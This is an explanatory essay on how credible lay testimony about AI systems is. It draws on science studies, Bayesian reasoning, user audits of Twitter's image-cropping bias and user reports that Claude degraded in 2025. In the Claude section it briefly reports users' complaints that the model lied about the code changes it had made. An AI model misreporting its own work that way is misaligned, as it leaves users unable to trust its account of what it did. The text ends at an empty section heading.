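# Lay Testimony and Non-Expert Critics in AI Safety, and How Their Credibility Is Judged

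## Who counts as a non-expert, and what makes testimony credible

Lay testimony is a claim about an AI system made by someone without recognised training or a job in AI, usually from their own experience. Examples include a user's complaint that a chatbot has begun to flatter her and a father's account to a legislature of what a chatbot wrote to his son. AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems do harm and how to prevent it, gets much of its early warning from such people, along with many false alarms. It depends on them because companies release general-purpose models to huge numbers of users, and no laboratory can test in advance everything those users will do.

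Companies, journalists, officials and courts have to decide which of these claims to believe, usually before anyone has established the facts. Many rely on credentials, meaning degrees, posts and publication records. These are some evidence of competence, but they are poorly suited to this subject. ChatGPT was released to the public only in late 2022, when no one had a formal qualification in how talking to a chatbot for six hours a day affects a person. Philosophers and sociologists had already debated the same problem in other sciences for decades, and most of the useful distinctions come from them.

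### Experience, skill, and neither

The term "non-expert" covers people who have little in common. Some have lived experience, which is first-hand knowledge of a harm or a use rather than knowledge from study or measurement. A patient who took a drug has it, as does a user who had a conversation with an AI model. Others have no credentials but can do the technical work, like a self-taught programmer who examines how a model works at home and finds a real flaw. Many others have opinions but neither the experience nor the skill.

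The standard terms for levels of expertise come from *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002). A sociologist who sets out to study physicists starts with no expertise in physics. After long immersion she may acquire interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do their work. She rarely reaches contributory expertise, the ability to do the work and add to it. Collins himself is the usual example of interactional expertise. According to a reviewer in *American Scientist*, he can talk about gravitational waves in a way that passes for expertise, though he cannot perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

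Neither definition mentions a certificate. On this account, specialists in a scientific dispute differ from other scientists in their experience of the problem, and a scientist from a distant field has no more to offer on it than any other citizen. Collins and Evans therefore call the phrase "lay expertise" an oxymoron. They prefer "experience-based experts" for the small groups who know a subject deeply but have no certificate in it.

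Experience alone does not make anyone an expert, and the theory's inventors give the example of a lifetime of lying in bed in the morning. Nor does every skill that takes practice count, such as drawing up an astrological chart. The inventors exclude astrology because it is not "continuous" with the relevant science, but they admit the theory is underdeveloped here and say little about how to judge whether a practice is continuous. That gap matters for self-taught theorists of AI, because disputes about their work are often over whether a home-made framework belongs to the field at all.

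The theory also gives reason, at times, to doubt the public's judgment. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a speeding train into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman invited viewers to conclude that the transport was safe. Other experts pointed out that the board had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, and that either could have made the crash worse if left in place. Millions of people had seen the crash but could not tell what it showed about safety.

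Having a stake is also different from having expertise. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers who buy up a district of hill farms overnight and keep the farmers on as managers. As the sheep's new owners, the financiers have a right to a say, but they know nothing about sheep. A bereaved parent's claim to a hearing likewise rests on having a stake, so it holds whether or not the parent understands how a language model works.

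### The sheep farmers

The farms in that thought experiment were real. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and other British uplands. The Ministry of Agriculture first said there was no danger, then on 20 June banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks. Lambs excrete half their caesium about every twelve days, and the ministry's scientists believed, based on research on lowland clay, that the soil would lock up the rest. But upland soil is mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up and the sheep ate it again. The restrictions at first covered some 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*). The last restrictions ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

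The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the Cumbrian farmers at length. The best-known episode in his *Misunderstood misunderstanding* is a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in on each plot. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but any hill farmer knew there was nowhere near enough of it.

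The farmers did less well on the source of the caesium. Many blamed Sellafield, the nuclear plant on the nearby coast, where the authorities had kept a 1957 reactor fire largely secret. The worst contamination lay in a crescent around the plant, and one farmer pointed out that steam from its cooling towers hit the fells just where the hot spots were. Scientists responded by measuring the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio falls as fallout ages. It was about one to ten in typical Sellafield material and one to two in fresh Chernobyl fallout. The scientists announced that the samples matched Chernobyl and that Sellafield was not responsible. Wynne records a later admission that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl, with the rest from sources that included weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Both the farmers who said that none of it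 came from Chernobyl and the scientists who ruled out Sellafield were therefore wrong.

When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted the isotope test, many talked about 1957. That was a sensible reason to trust an institution less, but it was not evidence of where the caesium came from. Contact with scientists rebuilt some trust. Nisbet describes farmers who helped take the measurements and discussed the results, and who came to believe scientists from a local research institute because these scientists lived nearby and spoke openly about what they did not know. Central government never regained the farmers' trust.

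The farmers were a small group of specialists in hill sheep, so they should not be taken as a sample of the public. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a later book modelled on the study, noted that residents interviewed about other local hazards mostly struggled to understand the science and did not know where to find reliable information.

### The AIDS activists

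*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) traces how American AIDS activists learned to talk to scientists in the scientists' own terms, which Wynne's farmers never did with the ministry's scientists. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture to researchers, but that Harrington later became an important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute in charge of the trials, thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

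Learning the vocabulary gave the activists access to discussions with researchers, and they contributed knowledge of how patients behave. Researchers wanted "clean" trials, with uniform subjects who had taken no other drugs. The activists knew that dying people would lie to get into such a trial and would secretly take other medicines, so the rules meant to keep the data clean were making it less reliable. Some medical statisticians, who had argued for years that trials should resemble ordinary practice, became their allies. Together they won broader entry criteria, more varied groups of subjects and permission for subjects to take other medicines during a trial. By the early 1990s, activists were voting members of the committees that oversaw the research.

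The activists' other main cause was faster drug approval, and their record on it is mixed. In 1991 the Food and Drug Administration approved the drug ddI because it slightly raised patients' immune cell counts, before the final results could show whether the rise meant better health. Formal rules for accelerated approval followed in 1992 and "seemed like a great victory", according to *TAG at 20*, a history by Treatment Action Group, which Harrington and others had founded. By 1996 Harrington conceded in *Access Versus Answers* that the activists' reforms seemed to be impeding the collection of useful evidence on safety and efficacy. Some activists had already changed course. When a new class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, was within months of fast approval, the group proposed a trial of 18,000 people lasting two to five years, with half of them on a placebo in addition to standard care,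 as Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported. Combinations that included those drugs cut AIDS deaths sharply from 1996, so the group's more cautious position might also have led to deaths.

The activists also did not speak for everyone with the disease. The leading figures were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. "I never represented people with AIDS," one woman told Epstein after she had left for medical school. "I represented activists." She was describing a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who come forward differ from those who do not.

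### Lippmann, Dewey and the public's part

Both precedents bear on an older American dispute. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to form a worthwhile opinion on every question. He thought they had little time and poor information, and could be swayed by propaganda, which he had written himself in the First World War. He wanted trained administrators to govern and the public to step in mainly to back or remove them.

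The philosopher John Dewey answered in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He granted that inquiry is work for experts, but argued that experts cut off from everyone else lose sight of the needs they are supposed to serve and become an oligarchy. The wearer of a shoe, he wrote, knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. The main disagreement is therefore whether specialists can find out which problems need solving without being told. The Cumbrian case partly supports both men, because the farmers knew exactly what their problems were but were half right about the cause.

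Public testing of generative AI, which produces text and images on request, has revived the dispute. Developers red-team their models, meaning they deliberately try to make them fail, and since 2023 several groups have opened such tests to the public. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, visitors attacked chatbots from the leading companies, with White House support. The Adversarial Nibbler competition collected prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures. In February 2024, organisers in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined testing with discussion of the part the systems might play in Black life.

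The public had a different role in each of these events. Adversarial Nibbler was designed to collect failures that engineers could fix. Someone who shares Lippmann's view could approve of that, since experts still make every decision. At the Tulsa meeting, participants were also asked what should count as a failure, which is Dewey's question. Both designs have problems. Some beginners found the tests overwhelming, as Lippmann would have predicted, and one student at a public event worried that the companies were harvesting valuable data under the cover of consultation. A user who presses the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer usually cannot find out whether anyone acted on the feedback.

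### Too little belief and too much

People who know a problem firsthand, like the wearer of Dewey's pinching shoe, still need others to believe them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for the wrong done to a speaker when a hearer's prejudice about who they are leads the hearer to believe them less than the evidence warrants. One of her examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in Alabama does not believe a black defendant over his white accusers.

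The definition requires both that the hearer believe the speaker too little and that prejudice be the reason. An engineer who dismisses a true complaint because the last fifty like it were unfounded has made a mistake but hasn't committed an injustice. The bentonite trial is harder to classify. The scientists clearly gave the farmers too little credit, but we can only infer from their conduct whether they looked down on farmers or never thought to ask them. The hardest cases are reports from people who say a chatbot fed their delusions, because a history of mental illness can be a reason to treat some details with care and also a pretext for ignoring the whole account.

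Credibility excess is the reverse case, in which people believe a speaker more than the evidence warrants because of who the speaker is. Fricker did not generally count it as testimonial injustice, since the speaker usually gains from it. José Medina objected in 2011 that when two people contradict each other, giving one too much credibility means giving the other too little. The jury in Lee's novel does both when it believes the accusers over the defendant. Medina seems to be right, at least about disputes between a company and its users. People without power can also receive excess credibility. A famous physicist may get it when he talks about AI, and so may a grieving mother, whose loss is certain but whose account of its cause is still open to question.

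### How a novice can choose

To judge whether someone was believed too much or too little, we need a standard for how much belief they deserved. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who cannot judge a subject directly could reach a justified view when two apparent experts disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

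Each of these ways to judge credibility has a weakness. A novice cannot check most of the premises in a technical argument, but she can notice when one side answers every objection and the other never does, though a practised debater can fake that. Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Yet a whole discipline may share a bias, in which case its members' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

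Track records may be the best of the five, because many claims that only a specialist can assess today become easy for anyone to check later. Almost nobody can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. The farmers' warning about penned sheep was a claim of this type, and after it came true the ministry had reason to take their next warning more seriously.

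One objection is that using the list well takes expertise, because someone has to know which credentials are relevant, which rebuttals are real and which past successes were lucky guesses. This is a fair worry about disputes over theory, but less so about most lay testimony on AI, which resembles eyewitness evidence. Goldman draws this contrast, noting that a juror who saw nothing can still ask whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. For a report about a chatbot, the equivalent check is corroboration, meaning support from a source independent of the person reporting, such as a chat log or the company's server records.

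### Weighing reports by Bayes' rule

Goldman's treatment of agreement rests on Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change belief. In its handiest form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds one gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

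In an example with invented numbers, users say that an update has made a chatbot get medicine doses wrong. One update in a hundred causes this kind of fault, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A user who looks up doses has a 50 per cent chance of reporting a fault if there is one, and a 10 per cent chance if there is none, because people misread and misremember. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50/10, or 5. It raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5 per cent, so the company could reasonably decide not to act at this point.

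If a second user reports the same fault without having heard of the first, the odds multiply by 5 again. For reports that may be connected, the second factor has to take the first report into account. Writing X and Y for the two reports and H for the claim, the combined ratio is

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

If the second user merely repeats what she read in the first one's post, she is just as likely to do so whether or not the fault is real. The second factor is then 1, and her report adds no evidence, nor does the ten-thousandth repetition. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A stranger who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more by counting the followers. A user who reads the post, runs her own test and is somewhat primed to see a fault falls between the extremes, and her ratio might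 be, say, 2.

| Number of reports | All independent (ratio 5 each) | Later users test after reading the first (ratio 2 each) | Later users only repeat (ratio 1 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 56% | 17% | 5% |
| 4 | 86% | 29% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 45% | 5% |

Five independent reports can make a very unlikely claim nearly certain if each report is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Prejudice can lead a hearer to lower that ratio from 5 to 1.5 for each speaker. The same five reports then leave the hearer only about 7 per cent confident in the claim, even though no single decision looks outrageous.

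The table assumes that someone picked five users and asked them. Real complaints come from whichever of millions of users choose to complain, and the silence of the rest is also evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company receives an average of ten complaints a week when nothing is wrong and thirty when an update has broken something. If complaints arrive independently at those steady rates, the likelihood ratio for a fault over no fault in a week with k complaints is 3ᵏ × e⁻²⁰. Ten complaints then favour "nothing is wrong" by about 8,000 to 1, even though all ten people are honest and complained independently. Thirty favour a fault by about 400,000 to 1. The company knows its usual rate but an outsider reading a forum does not, which is part of why it was so hard to judge from outside the complaints in 2025 and 2026 that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had got worse.

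One good record can be stronger evidence than several witnesses. If a saved log of a wrong dose is a thousand times more likely to exist when the fault is real than when it is not, that log alone raises the probability of a fault from 1 per cent to 91 per cent, more than four independent witnesses would. It would not show whether the update caused the fault or the chatbot had been getting the dose wrong all along.

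## Twitter's image cropping and audits by ordinary users

A user-driven audit is a test of an AI system that its ordinary users start and run themselves. One of the best known began by accident in September 2020, as The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its 'racist' image cropping algorithm* recounts. Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, wanted to show on Twitter that the video-call program Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face, so he posted a picture of the two of them side by side. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures to fit its feed, and the preview showed only Madland. He flipped the picture to swap their positions, and the preview still showed only him.

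Other users started making their own test pictures. On 19 September the programmer Tony Arcieri posted tall, narrow images with the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell regardless of which end he was at. PetaPixel's *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reported that people retweeted the post more than 76,000 times within about two days. Some replied that the software must be responding to McConnell's red tie, so Arcieri swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared. When he inverted the colours, Obama appeared instead. Others varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

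Some people got the opposite result. Höppner (2020) reported in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* that the German broadcaster DW had paired the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, then the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, and that the preview hid the white man both times. Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, posted 92 images from a standard set of face photographs. The crop kept the Black face in 52 and the white face in 40. In *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, Prabhu told VentureBeat he feared that people would cite those figures as proof that the software was not racist. The figures don't show whether the software was biased, because a fair coin tossed 92 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

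### The test before launch

Twitter had used the system since 2018. It relied on a saliency model, which estimates how likely each point in a picture is to catch a viewer's eye. Engineers had trained the model on recordings of where people look. The software cropped each picture around the highest-scoring point.

A spokesperson said Twitter had tested the model for bias before launch and found no evidence of it. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) described the test method on 1 October. Staff compared white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women. For each comparison they ran 200 trials, each time putting two faces in one image and recording which had the highest-scoring point. The company admitted it should have published the method when it launched the crop.

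A test of that size could easily have missed the problem. With 200 trials and no bias at all, chance alone will often move the result several percentage points from an even split. The usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points either way.

Twitter's researchers later measured a split of 54 to 46 in favour of white faces. If the same split held for the pictures in the first test, its 200 trials had only about a one in five chance of producing a statistically significant result. The company could truthfully say it had found no evidence of bias, but the test was weak evidence that the cropping was unbiased.

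### What the later audits found

Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, ran a much larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They took photographs of celebrities from the public database Wikidata and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings of these groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and noted which person the highest-scoring point fell on. They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point.

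Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported its results as distances from an even split, so an "8% difference" in favour of women means that the algorithm picked the woman 58 per cent of the time. It picked white people over Black people 54 per cent of the time, with a wider gap among women (57 to 43) than among men (52 to 48). The users were therefore right about race, but the average effect was far smaller than the McConnell pictures suggested. Some users had also complained that the crop favoured men over women, but on these photographs it favoured women.

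Individual pictures looked so extreme because the software used only the highest score. If one face scored slightly above another, the software chose it for the crop every time someone posted the same picture. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the largest value. Arcieri's versions of one picture were therefore closer to a single trial than to several independent ones.

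Yee and colleagues suspected that contrast explained part of the effect. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference among men switched to Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. Prabhu's 92 trials, in which the crop more often chose Black faces, had used a plain white background. They call the explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the result.

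Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, working outside Twitter, tested the format that users had complained about. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, they copied the dimensions of the Obama–McConnell image, with a face at each end and a long white space between them. They used standardised portraits with neutral expressions and made 500 images for each pairing. The disparities were much larger in this layout.

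| Pairing | Crop kept the white person: Yee and colleagues | Crop kept the white person: Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White man, Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman, Black woman | 57% | 82% |
| White woman, Black man | 64% | 90% |

White men and Black women were almost level in the outside test, at 244 to 256. Prabhu and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as the true size of the bias, because changing the picture's proportions, lighting or background could transform the results, and anyone could choose settings to fit the story they wanted to tell. They also ran the original McConnell picture through two other companies' software. Google's kept Obama. Apple's model gave its highest score to McConnell's red tie, as the tie theory had wrongly supposed Twitter's did.

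Users also complained that the crop cut off women's heads and showed their bodies. In January 2019 it did this to both women, but neither man, in a picture of four AI researchers. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women. In each group they found about three where the crop missed the head, usually because it had landed on something like the number on a sports shirt. They concluded that there was no evidence of bias towards women's bodies. Prabhu's team instead collected 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, in front of backdrops covered with logos, because users had been posting pictures of that kind. The crop centred on the body in 138 of them, or 41 per cent.

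The two findings are compatible. Both teams thought that lettering and logos were pulling the crop downwards, and red-carpet photographs are full of them. Users who reported the bad crops were right, but those who thought the model had learned to focus on women's bodies were probably wrong about the cause. The Cumbrian farmers were also reliable about what they saw and less reliable about why it happened. In *Critique on "Image Cropping on Twitter"*, Prabhu faulted the company for leaving its users' examples out of its study, although it had better access to them than anyone. The criticism is fair, since those examples would have shown Twitter the conditions under which the crop failed most often.

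### Removing the crop, and paying for more faults

Yee and colleagues recommended removing the crop whatever the percentages, because even a perfectly unbiased model would take away people's choice of how to present themselves, and no model could determine what a photograph meant to the person posting it. In March 2021 Twitter began testing a version of its phone app that showed ordinary-sized photographs in full, and it released the change to everyone in May. The company now agreed that cropping was "a decision best made by people".

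That summer Twitter published the model and offered prizes for finding more harms in it. The idea came from security "bug bounties", in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. The week-long contest drew more than 30 entries, one from a high-school student. The winner showed that making a face slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine raised its score. Other entrants found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes and lighter-skinned emojis over darker ones.

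Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* acknowledged that entrants had covered groups the company's own work had not, including older people, disabled people and those who write in non-Western languages. It also said that some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. A member of Twitter's ethics team said at the awards ceremony that finding all these biases would have taken the team a year.

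### Why expert teams miss what users see

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) gave a name to what the Twitter users had done. They define everyday algorithm auditing as the ways users detect, understand and question a system's harmful behaviour while using it. They found a common pattern in the 15 cases they gathered. Someone comes across a fault and tells others, people propose and test explanations, and sometimes the company fixes the problem. An audit can stop at any of these stages or go back to an earlier one.

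Shen and colleagues give several reasons why professional auditors miss such faults. An auditor may not have the background to recognise an output as offensive, or to think of looking for it. People also use products in ways their makers did not foresee, and some harms appear only in a particular social setting. One company's team spent months removing racial and gender bias from its image-captioning software. After release, users pointed out that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Users could spot the error without technical training, but only after someone had uploaded a picture of one of these buildings.

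How much evidence users need depends on the fault, and sometimes one example is enough. When the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as gorillas, no one had to show that it did this more often to Black people than to white people, because it should never have done it at all. Other claims need a comparison. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney saw an advertisement suggesting an arrest record when she searched for her own name, and then had to search for many other names to find out whether Google showed such advertisements more often for Black-sounding ones. The claim about Twitter's crop was also comparative, but many users argued as though a few striking pictures could settle it, as did some who posted counterexamples.

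The 15 cases do not show how often users are right, because Shen and colleagues started with famous examples and found the rest through news and social media, where complaints that came to nothing are less likely to appear. Not all the auditors were lay people. Sweeney was a professor, and many of the Twitter users had some technical background, though few knew much about this kind of algorithm. The auditors often benefited from having both lived experience and enough skill to follow it up.

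Publicity is a poor guide to whether an audit is correct. Small-business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They organised on Yelp's forums, attracted wide press coverage and went to court, where they lost for lack of evidence. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel they had given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. They were right, and anyone could check it, but the site gave them no way to talk to each other and they got little press coverage. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

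### Testing whether lay people can audit

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched 23 people look for bias in Google Images. The researchers recruited participants through social media, Craigslist and community mailing lists, and chose them for a wide range of backgrounds. In an hour-long interview, each participant thought aloud while searching for a librarian, a "thug", one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding, which the researchers had picked because they expected skewed results. Participants usually noticed the expected bias and often noticed others. For example, the researchers had chosen the wedding search partly because it returned few same-sex couples, and several participants pointed out that it also showed no disabled people.

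Participants then tried their own searches and kept a diary for two weeks. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. In 126 reports the participant explained why the behaviour might be harmful, but only 84 gave any sign that an algorithm was involved, and only 77 met both conditions. A company employee would therefore have had to read about two reports to find one that described a harmful algorithm. This result may overstate how well ordinary users do, because the researchers had told participants to look for harmful bias, encouraged them to send in doubtful cases and paid them five dollars a report.

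In the last stage, groups of three to five people chose reports to investigate together. One group chose a search for "engineers" that returned mostly civil engineers, although more serious faults were available. DeVos and colleagues still found discussion valuable, because participants drew on different experiences to interpret a result. Personal experience of bias also guided where people looked. What a group finds will therefore depend heavily on who is in it. Nobody who described themselves as "very conservative" volunteered for this study, and half as many men as women took part, although the researchers had invited every man who applied.

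Crowds on social media also miss problems. When a user pointed out in January 2019 that Twitter had cropped the heads off two women, hardly anyone joined in. The complaint of racial bias in the same software spread widely 20 months later. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 may have made people readier to notice it, but they leave the question open. Either way, the small response in 2019 was not evidence that the fault was rare.

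Software can help lay people get from a few examples to a pattern, which is the step they find hardest. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022, *End-User Audits*) built a tool called IndieLabel and tried it on Perspective API, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity. A user rates a few comments, and the tool compares those ratings with many other people's to predict how the user would judge thousands more. It then shows where the predictions differ most from Perspective's scores, so that the user can inspect those comments and write a report.

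In the evaluation, seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel. They identified problems that professional audits had already found and raised others that had received less attention. For instance, Perspective let through veiled remarks that stigmatise a group, and penalised slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. This is good evidence that lay people can add to an expert audit when they have the right tool. It is weaker evidence of how common each fault is, because the tool's predictions can be wrong and a user's disagreement with a score doesn't by itself prove the score wrong.

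Generative AI is harder for ordinary users to audit. Everyone who posted the McConnell picture got the same crop, in public, and could change one detail and try again. An image generator can produce something different each time from the same request, and most people use chatbots in private. Deng and colleagues (2025) designed *WeAudit* for these conditions. It lets users compare the pictures a generator produces for different requests, discuss them with other users and report what they find. The researchers tested it with users over three weeks, then interviewed professional generative AI developers. The system helped users notice and think through possible harms and describe them in a form that developers could act on. Companies find it much harder to use a complaint that doesn't include the request that produced the image or anything to compare the image with.

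### The case for public involvement, and its costs

In *How Public Involvement Can Improve the Science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) argue that people affected by a system should help evaluate it because the results will be more accurate, and because it is fairer. They identify five parts of a study where the public can help: equipoise, explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation. Equipoise, a term from medical trials, means genuine uncertainty about which answer is right, and is part of what makes a study worth doing.

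The Twitter case illustrates several of the five. Users gave the company a reason to reopen a question it thought it had settled. They proposed explanations, some of which were wrong but easy to test. Most importantly, they could have improved the measurement. Twitter's researchers chose celebrity portraits and found almost no crops centred on women's bodies, while the outside team used the kind of photograph users had complained about and found such crops in two out of five pictures.

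Matias and Price also address the usual objections, including that participants are subjective, that their reports are unreliable and that findings from one group may not apply to others. Part of the answer to the last objection is that volunteers can usefully suggest what to test even if they are unlike the rest of the public, although estimating how often a fault occurs takes a properly chosen sample. Twitter's users could find bad crops, but they needed a designed experiment to learn how the software treated faces in general.

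Auditors also need to be paid. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril calculated that the five winners of Twitter's contest shared $7,000, about two weeks' wages for a software engineer, while roughly 25 other entrants got nothing. The average reward for a security flaw was above $10,000. Companies pay that much partly because they must by law disclose data breaches, and Kayser-Bril saw no similar pressure to find bias. The users who exposed the problem in 2020 were unpaid, and if audits rely on unpaid work, they will come mostly from people with time to spare.

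## Users who said Claude had got worse, 2025 and 2026

By July 2023 many users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were convinced that it had got worse. Peter Welinder of OpenAI denied that the company had made it "dumber" and suggested that people notice more faults the more they use a model (The Decoder, *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*, 2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou then asked the March and June versions whether various numbers were prime, and the June version did far worse (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers, leaving out the easy ones, and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Chen and colleagues later added composite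 numbers, including easy ones, and still found that accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, with the June version calling almost every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued more broadly that changed behaviour need not mean lost capability, because a model may still be able to do a task with a different prompt. They granted that this is little comfort to users whose usual prompts have stopped working.

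Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm whether its models had got worse, as users claimed. Two years later, users made the same complaint about Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic eventually searched its own systems and published what it found, so we can compare what users said with what had gone wrong.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

The complaints began in early August 2025 and came mostly from people who used Claude to write code. One Reddit user wrote that it had become "significantly dumber" and had ignored its own plan. Others reported that it lied about the changes it had made. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reported that some users suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling the model, or of swapping in a "quantised" copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and costs less to run. It also reported that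 others blamed the complainers for letting their conversations run too long or their code grow too complicated.

Anthropic published its explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in September. Its engineers had found three bugs, all in the systems that deliver the models to users. The first began on 5 August, when routing software started sending about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change unintentionally greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August.

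The second bug, on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to a token (a word or part of a word) that rarely belonged in the text. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programmers got obvious syntax errors. The third bug affected the step in which the software picks the next token at random from the most likely candidates. To save time, the software found those candidates with an approximate method. A change in late August exposed a fault in this method, which sometimes discarded the most likely token. Whether the fault appeared depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

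Routing was also "sticky". Once the system had sent a request to a wrong server, it usually sent the follow-ups there too, so one user could truthfully report repeated bad replies while another, using the same model, truthfully reported none. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for reading, writing and running code, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even if only 0.8 per cent of messages are misrouted, someone who sends 45 has about a 30 per cent chance of at least one going to the wrong server, assuming the system routes each message independently. Sticky routing concentrates the bad replies on fewer people, who then get several in a row.

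Anthropic gave several reasons for not noticing the bugs sooner. Its evaluations, which are structured tests of its models, missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Staff knew that complaints had jumped on 29 August but did not at first connect them with that day's change to load balancing.

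### Why a small fault hides in the total

The company also wrote that it could not at first tell the reports from the normal ups and downs of user feedback. An example with invented numbers suggests that this is believable. Suppose users complain about one in every 1,000 good replies and one in every 100 bad ones. If a fault spoils a share f of replies, and a spoiled reply is r times as likely as a good one to draw a complaint, then

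total complaints = usual complaints × [1 + f × (r − 1)]

Here r is 10. For every million replies, the complaints are:

| Share of replies spoiled | Complaints about good replies | Complaints about bad replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.8% | 992 | 80 | 1,072 |
| 16% | 840 | 1,600 | 2,440 |

At 0.8 per cent, the total rises by only 7 per cent. A steady count of 1,000 varies by about 30 either way by chance, so the extra 72 complaints would stand out if nothing else changed. But complaints also vary with the day of the week, new features and whatever people are arguing about online, so a rise of 7 per cent would worry nobody. The fault would be obvious at 16 per cent, but at 0.8 per cent the total would double only if users complained about one bad reply in eight.

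Sorting the complaints by server would have exposed the smaller fault too. The 8,000 misdirected requests led to 80 complaints, when 8 would have been expected. But only the company can sort them this way, and it first has to think of comparing the servers.

### Three changes in March and April 2026

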